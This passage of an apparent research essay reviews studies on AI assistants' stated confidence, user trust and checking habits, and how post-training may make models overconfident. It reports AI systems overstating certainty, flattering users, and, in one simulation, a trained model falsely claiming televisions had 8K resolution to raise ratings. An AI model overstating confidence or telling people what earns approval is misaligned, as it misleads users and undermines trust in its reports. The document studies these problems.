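The group that saw random outcomes, unrelated to the forecasts, reported the least trust. Twenty cases were evidently enough for people to notice that a forecaster was useless, but not that its percentages were a few points too high or low. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on how long it takes to expose a small exaggeration. With only 30 to 35 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed a modest preference for calibration.

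Another version had a larger effect on decisions. According to prospect theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so Nizri and colleagues compensated by making the calibrated percentages more extreme. With their formula, a true 80% appears as about 94%, and a true 20% as about 13%.

People's decisions followed these adjusted percentages more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments, but their reported trust didn't rise. The adjustment was meant to help people act on the true probability, but the displayed numbers are overconfident by the ordinary definition. A company that wanted users to act on its AI's advice would have reason to make the same adjustment, whether or not doing so helped the users.

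### Hedges in words

AI assistants usually express doubt in words, if at all. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how this wording affects people's reliance on AI. They showed bilingual participants hard trivia questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

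In every language, people relied heavily on answers with confident openings, although about 15% of the answers that GPT-4o gave with strong certainty in a separate test were wrong. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Japanese speakers hedge more often, so a hedge may be a weaker sign of real doubt to a Japanese listener. The models also hedged more in Japanese, but people discounted those hedges enough to cancel the benefit.

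Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, even more than on answers with phrases such as "I'm certain". They also cite work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. That resembles the results for human advisors, who often did at least as well with a realistic percentage as with a flat prediction.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how "I'm not sure, but…" affects people's reliance on language models and trust in them. More recent work has examined whether hedges appear on the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first added hedges only to an AI's wrong answers. People's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers hardly changed.

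They could do this only because they knew which answers were wrong. When the hedges depended on the system's own measure of uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong answers and 13 on right ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points for the hedged wrong answers and 18 points for right answers overall, but neither change was statistically significant. Users can respond sensibly to well-placed hedges, but an AI can't place them well if it can't tell when it is wrong.

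Showing uncertainty can also discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking doubt in an AI's answer. Marking individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, made people agree with the AI more. Marking uncertainty about how things in the answer were related made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, but didn't increase agreement. People seem to have used the markings in place of their own checks. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people checked confident advisors less, but an admission of doubt can evidently have a similar effect if it looks like a guide to which parts are safe to trust.

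People don't always like direct, confident answers best. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims and let them ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. Direct advice was among the styles that helped accuracy most, but participants preferred a style that offered related context instead of a verdict. This result is tentative because each style was used for only five claims, and the claims differed between styles.

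### Confidence that spreads to the user

An AI's confidence can affect how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted strangers' incomes. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and another 40 alone. While they worked with the AI, their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and the effect persisted when they worked alone again. Feedback on each decision reduced this effect.

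People who consult an AI can become surer without becoming more accurate, which weight of advice doesn't measure. They may then rely on their own judgment when they should ask for help, or pass on the AI's answer with more confidence than they would otherwise have had. Their colleagues then hear a confident human advisor and may not know that the confidence came from an AI.

### The experiment that is still missing

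Sah and colleagues varied confidence, accuracy and feedback in the same experiment, and made some people pay for feedback. None of these AI studies does all of that. Jones and colleagues varied accuracy and feedback but not confidence. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues comes closest in its treatment of confidence, but it combined feedback with an explicit warning and tested people with and without this help in separate experiments. Dhuliawala, Nizri and their colleagues always showed participants the outcomes.

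A directly comparable experiment would randomly assign people to an AI that sounds sure or one that sounds unsure, with both giving the same answers. Participants would then get free feedback, no feedback, or the option to check the answers at a cost. This could show whether people penalise an overconfident AI when they can judge it only by its results, and whether its confidence stops them from checking. If the exaggeration were as small as in the city photographs experiment, the experiment would need a long series of questions.

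## What the findings predict for AI assistants

Until someone runs that experiment, predictions about AI assistants must rest partly on studies of human advisors. Both sides of the dispute expect confidence to win trust at first. After that, trust seems to depend on whether the advisee learns the outcome. With an AI assistant, how soon that happens varies with the question. A programmer sees within seconds that a script has crashed, an investor waits years to learn how a pension plan turned out, and someone who asks why a friendship ended may never find out.

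Three things should affect how much an assistant loses by being confidently wrong: what it costs the user to check, how many comparable answers the user sees, and whether the user can blame the AI for a failure. The entries in this table are judgments, not measurements:

| Kind of answer | Cost of checking | Comparable answers | Can the user blame the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs or fails | Seconds | Dozens a week for a regular programmer | Usually |
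| Financial, career or health advice | Months or years of waiting | A few big decisions in a lifetime | Seldom with any certainty |
| Historical motives, personal quarrels | No decisive check exists | Many, but none with a known outcome | No |

### Code that runs or fails

Programmers have to run the assistant's code anyway, so checking it takes almost no extra work. When it crashes, the obvious explanation is that the assistant made a mistake, although the programmer may have described the task badly.

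The human studies predict that an assistant that wrongly writes "this fixes the bug" will lose more credibility than one that warned the fix might not work. This is an inference from Sah and colleagues' photograph experiments, in which the confident advisors who were always wrong got the lowest ratings. Jones and colleagues measured a simpler effect with AI. The students in their study relied less on a language model with a bad record if they had learned which of its answers were wrong.

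The penalty may not change what programmers do next. When feedback was free, confidence had no significant effect on whether participants in Sah and colleagues' study followed advice. Programmers may similarly ignore the assistant's tone and just run the code. The penalty should therefore mainly affect which assistant they recommend or pay for.

Researchers could test the calibration hypothesis by giving programmers identical code from two assistants, one that sounds sure and one that admits doubt. If programmers still rated the sure one at least as highly after seeing the code fail a few dozen times, the hypothesis would have failed under the conditions most favorable to it.

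Some faults in code don't appear on the first run. A program with a security hole may seem to work until someone exploits it a year later, so the prediction for advice with late outcomes fits this case better.

### Advice with late or unclear outcomes

People act on AI advice about serious matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

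Users will often struggle to judge an AI assistant's advice afterwards. If a recommended share falls, the whole market may have fallen with it, and a backache that clears up after a week of stretching might have cleared up anyway. People change career only a few times, so even when a move clearly fails, they have little to compare it with.

The findings suggest that a confident assistant will gain trust early and keep most of it, because users will see few bad outcomes, see them late and find them easy to explain away. This is an inference from the human studies, in which advisees without feedback relied heavily on confidence. No experiment has followed users of confident and hedging assistants long enough to test it.

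The written history that many AI assistants keep could weaken this prediction, because a user can look up exactly what the assistant wrote about an investment two years earlier. A consultant who sounded sure but gave the advice only in a meeting leaves no such record. But the history helps only if the user goes back to it and the assistant stated how sure it was. Without that statement, fluent prose can sound confident and still leave room to deny later that the advice was meant as certain.

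A study that followed users for several years could refute the prediction if it found that users who got confident advice that failed lost more trust in the assistant than users who got hedged advice that failed. The researchers would have to avoid reminding users what the assistant had written.

### Questions that nothing settles

Users can't always check an assistant's explanation of why a general hesitated before a battle, as they can check the battle's date. Questions about other people's motives are similarly hard to check, and users ask them much more often. When advisees can't see whether advice was right, they tend to judge an advisor by how much it agrees with their own opinion, as Pescetelli and Yeung found with virtual advisors. An assistant that confidently agrees with the user should therefore seem the most competent, and no later event will correct that impression.

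Some evidence on AI is consistent with these findings. *Tailored to you* describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models gave more flattering advice than people did, and that this advice could make users less willing to act for others' benefit.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some, the assistant gave definite verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate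 or severe risk got more approval than average. The researchers didn't separate confidence from flattery, so users may have liked the agreement more than the certainty.

Not everyone will respond this way. The more reflective participants in Palmeira and Heath's experiments distrusted high confidence about unpredictable matters before seeing any outcome. Similar users may distrust an assistant that claims to know what a stranger was thinking. The prediction would be wrong if most users, without seeing any outcomes, came to prefer an assistant that admitted it couldn't know.

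### How often users check

Many answers fall between these kinds, because users can check them immediately but must make a little effort to do so. Confirming the capital of Kiribati, for example, takes a click or a search. This situation resembles the photograph experiment in which participants had to pay for feedback and seldom did.

Browsing records suggest that people rarely follow the links an AI provides. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, including 12,593 searches that produced an AI summary. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

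*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that the differences in clicks and ended sessions remained after adjusting for key features of the search. Searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, which could explain some of the difference. Google rejected the findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew may also have missed some clicks because it collected at most three links from each summary, and did so in April for searches made in March.

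People who don't click a chatbot's links may simply prefer to check its answers elsewhere. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could consult a chatbot, the links it gave or other websites. Most made little use of the chatbot's links, but only 13% consulted no source during the task, and other websites were the most common choice. However, people may check more when an experimenter has given them a task and they know someone is watching.

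People may not click on an assistant's references even when they know accuracy matters. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at only about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for an assistant whose references were poor.

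Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has the best figures on how often users check what an assistant tells them. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. Anthropic reports that users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations that produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool, and in 9.2% of the others. They questioned the assistant's reasoning in 13% of the artifact conversations and 16.2% of the others. The sample left out very short chats and probably contained many early adopters.

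Anthropic could see only what users typed, so a programmer who ran the code and found that it worked would not be counted as having checked it. These figures therefore can't show that people check code less than they check facts. The low rates are better evidence that people rarely check factual claims, though users may also check those in their heads or in another window.

People describe themselves as more careful than the logs suggest. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. These answers don't contradict the logs, because people don't act on most of what they read and may check only what they act on. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported checking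 to a moderate degree, but not consistently or systematically. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people answered a survey after briefly using a research assistant with compulsory points for human review, and 22 said they would trust its summaries without further checking.

It is unclear whether confident assistants escape scrutiny, as confident human advisors did in Sah and colleagues' experiment. Pyae's survey found no detectable link between how much people trusted chatbots and how often they said they checked them (a correlation of 0.01). If the same is true of how often people actually check, an assistant might gain trust without discouraging checks. But Pyae asked about trust in general, and people may still not check a particular answer because it sounds certain.

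It is less clear how an assistant's work divides among the three kinds of answer. In Anthropic's sample, 12.3% of conversations produced an artifact. This is only a rough guide to how much work gets tested immediately, because some artifacts were documents that can't be run, and assistants also give code in ordinary messages.

### How overconfident the models are

A perfectly calibrated assistant would lose no credibility if users checked its confidence against its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

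That nine-point gap combines very different results. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems from a law school admission test, of which they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, nearly all of the models were underconfident.

Logic and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote a test that varies difficulty directly. A model is given a person's sex and current age, and guesses the age at which they will die. It then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability.

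| Questions about age at death | Stated confidence | Real chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year, all models | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years, all models | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| All ranges, reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| All ranges, chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not nearly enough. People make the same mistake. Michael and colleagues think this happens because confidence is a noisy sign of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. The overall nine-point gap therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

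The five models marketed for reasoning did much better than the six chat models. Their confidence also followed the real probabilities more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. But estimating lifespans from well-known statistics is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

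Older models had much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on harder reasoning problems. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, on generated questions they were unlikely to have seen. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who answered a sample of the same questions were 70% confident and got 66% right.

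Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they saw the model's confidence too. When a model was 80% to 90% confident in an answer, seeing it didn't improve people's accuracy but still made them more overconfident.

Better models could make the remaining overconfidence harder to notice. A user who checks answers from a model that is 88% confident and right 79% of the time gains evidence of overconfidence at an average rate of

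0.79 × ln(0.79 ÷ 0.88) + 0.21 × ln(0.21 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 0.0323

per answer. By the method used earlier for human advisors, reaching 20-to-1 odds takes about 93 checked answers. Now suppose that models improve but still make 1.75 times as many mistakes as their confidence implies, which is the ratio in Michael and colleagues' averages:

| Stated confidence | Right | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|---|
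| 88% | 79% | About 93 |
| 94% | 89.5% | About 200 |
| 98.8% | 97.9% | About 1,070 |

Nearly all the evidence that a model is overconfident comes from its mistakes, and a better model makes fewer of them. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy also has to shrink eventually, because a model that is right 97.9% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even if that model claimed complete certainty, a user would have to check about 48 answers, on average, to find the first mistake.

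Suppose a user has three conversations a day and checks one answer in 9.2% of them, the rate at which Claude users checked facts when there was no artifact. That user would need about 11 months to expose the model in the top row and more than ten years to expose the one in the bottom row. A programmer who runs all the code the assistant writes would need far less time. These times are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the assistant states a percentage, which ordinary answers usually don't include.

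### Training on judgments made before the outcome

Users reward or punish an assistant's confidence, and so do the people who rate its answers during training. Developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant through further training, or post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers and choose the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

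A rater who compares two pieces of career advice has to choose before anyone knows how the career turns out. Sah and colleagues' participants who received no feedback were in much the same position, and they found confident advisors more credible whether or not the advisors were right. If raters respond the same way, training on their choices will teach the assistant to sound sure.

Developers can pay raters to look up facts, and a program can test code or arithmetic. The concern therefore applies mainly to advice whose outcome is known only later, and to factual answers that raters could check but don't.

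A simulation shows that the timing of the judgment can matter. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise shoppers, using a larger model to play the customers and rate the advice. When the simulated customers rated the conversation before learning whether the product met their needs, their satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of their purchases fell. In one example, the trained model falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

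When the customers saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the model correctly stated that none of the televisions had 8K. Models trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. But the model's fault had been making false claims, not overstating their probability, so the simulation supports the concern that outcomes come too late to inform ratings more than the idea that raters like confidence.

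Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that approval of potentially harmful conversations was below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average when users had instead come to hold distorted beliefs. Users who hadn't discovered the problem had no reason to rate the assistant lower. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that learning the outcome caused the difference in ratings.

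A conversation can also be pleasant without bringing any lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with users lifted their mood slightly in the moment but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over a month.

The most direct evidence about confidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models whose developers had released both versions. It measured confidence by the probability that a model assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question. Confidence and accuracy differed by about 6 points on average before post-training and about 22 points afterwards in the usual chat format, although the models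 also answered more questions correctly after post-training.

Post-training harmed calibration in these models, but raters' preference for confidence may not have been the cause, since post-training includes other steps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite partial evidence for this cause from Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often gave confident answers higher scores whether or not they were correct. Training on those scores would teach an assistant to be overconfident.

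Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' own results suggest another cause. Depending on the measure, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from the user. A preference among raters for confident answers doesn't obviously explain that difference.

Some evidence also suggests that post-training does less damage than the 22-point figure implies. Tian and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, found that post-trained models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers, the only kind of confidence users see. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were also post-trained, and they were close to calibrated on the lifespan questions. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for percentages, the post-trained models were still worse calibrated than the originals.

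Raters may not always prefer certainty. Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept a prediction with a realistic percentage about as readily as a definite one, though they dislike "I am not sure". If people who rate AI answers react the same way, training might discourage vague hedges without discouraging realistic percentages. There is good evidence that post-training can make models overconfident, but only moderate evidence that human raters are the main reason.

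### One advisor with millions of clients

The calculations above assume that each user learns about the assistant only from their own experience. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users, according to a 2025 figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, and no lawyer or financial advisor has had that many clients. If users could share what they learned, they would expose the assistant's overconfidence almost immediately, even if each of them checked very little.

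Public tests can already reveal exaggeration that a typical user would need years to detect, and anyone can read the results. Michael and colleagues used about 6,300 questions per model after cleaning their data, enough to detect even the smallest exaggeration in the table above.

When journalists and fact-checkers debunk a false story, an AI assistant may correct its answer about that story without becoming more reliable or less confident in general. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Grok and one Gemini model later used the articles to correct their answers about fake images of Earth, but two other Gemini models kept giving false information. On another story, Grok corrected one error and introduced a new one.

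Business customers could judge assistants most strictly. A company that uses an assistant for thousands of customer enquiries can count complaints and refunds, and can switch to another assistant. Its checks would then also protect people who never check an assistant's answers. This part of the optimistic case is an inference, and companies have little reason to share their results with competitors.

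Even a good public record may not help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer. A user who had read Michael and colleagues' paper might subtract nine points from every percentage. On the hardest lifespan questions, the corrected figure would still be about 16 points too high, and on the easiest ones it would be about 20 points too low. The user would need to know how hard the question was for that model. Developers also replace models often, so a record may describe a model the user can no longer choose.

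Li and colleagues found that people responded when warned directly about an overconfident AI, although the warning hardly improved their decisions. Users might therefore respond to a warning next to the answer in a way they wouldn't to a published paper.

Without such a warning, users may rely on signs that don't indicate accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions and told them to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. The study found no statistically significant link between citing sources and being right across the six models.

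Users of a scientific research tool seem to reward quality only modestly. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found in the tool's logs that 62.3% of users returned after a report that an AI judge rated as high quality, and 54.7% returned after a low-quality one. Fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If this is typical, developers will learn about most failures slowly and lose few users over them.

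The public record also needs to include how confident models were, because an accuracy ranking like the news test's can't show whether a model was sure of its wrong answers. A test that counts only correct answers can even reward overconfidence. If a model has a 25% chance of guessing each of 100 hard questions correctly, it will score about 25 if it guesses every time and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know, so a developer who wants a high ranking has reason to train it to guess. Scoring the model's stated probabilities by their squared distance from the actual outcomes would remove that incentive.
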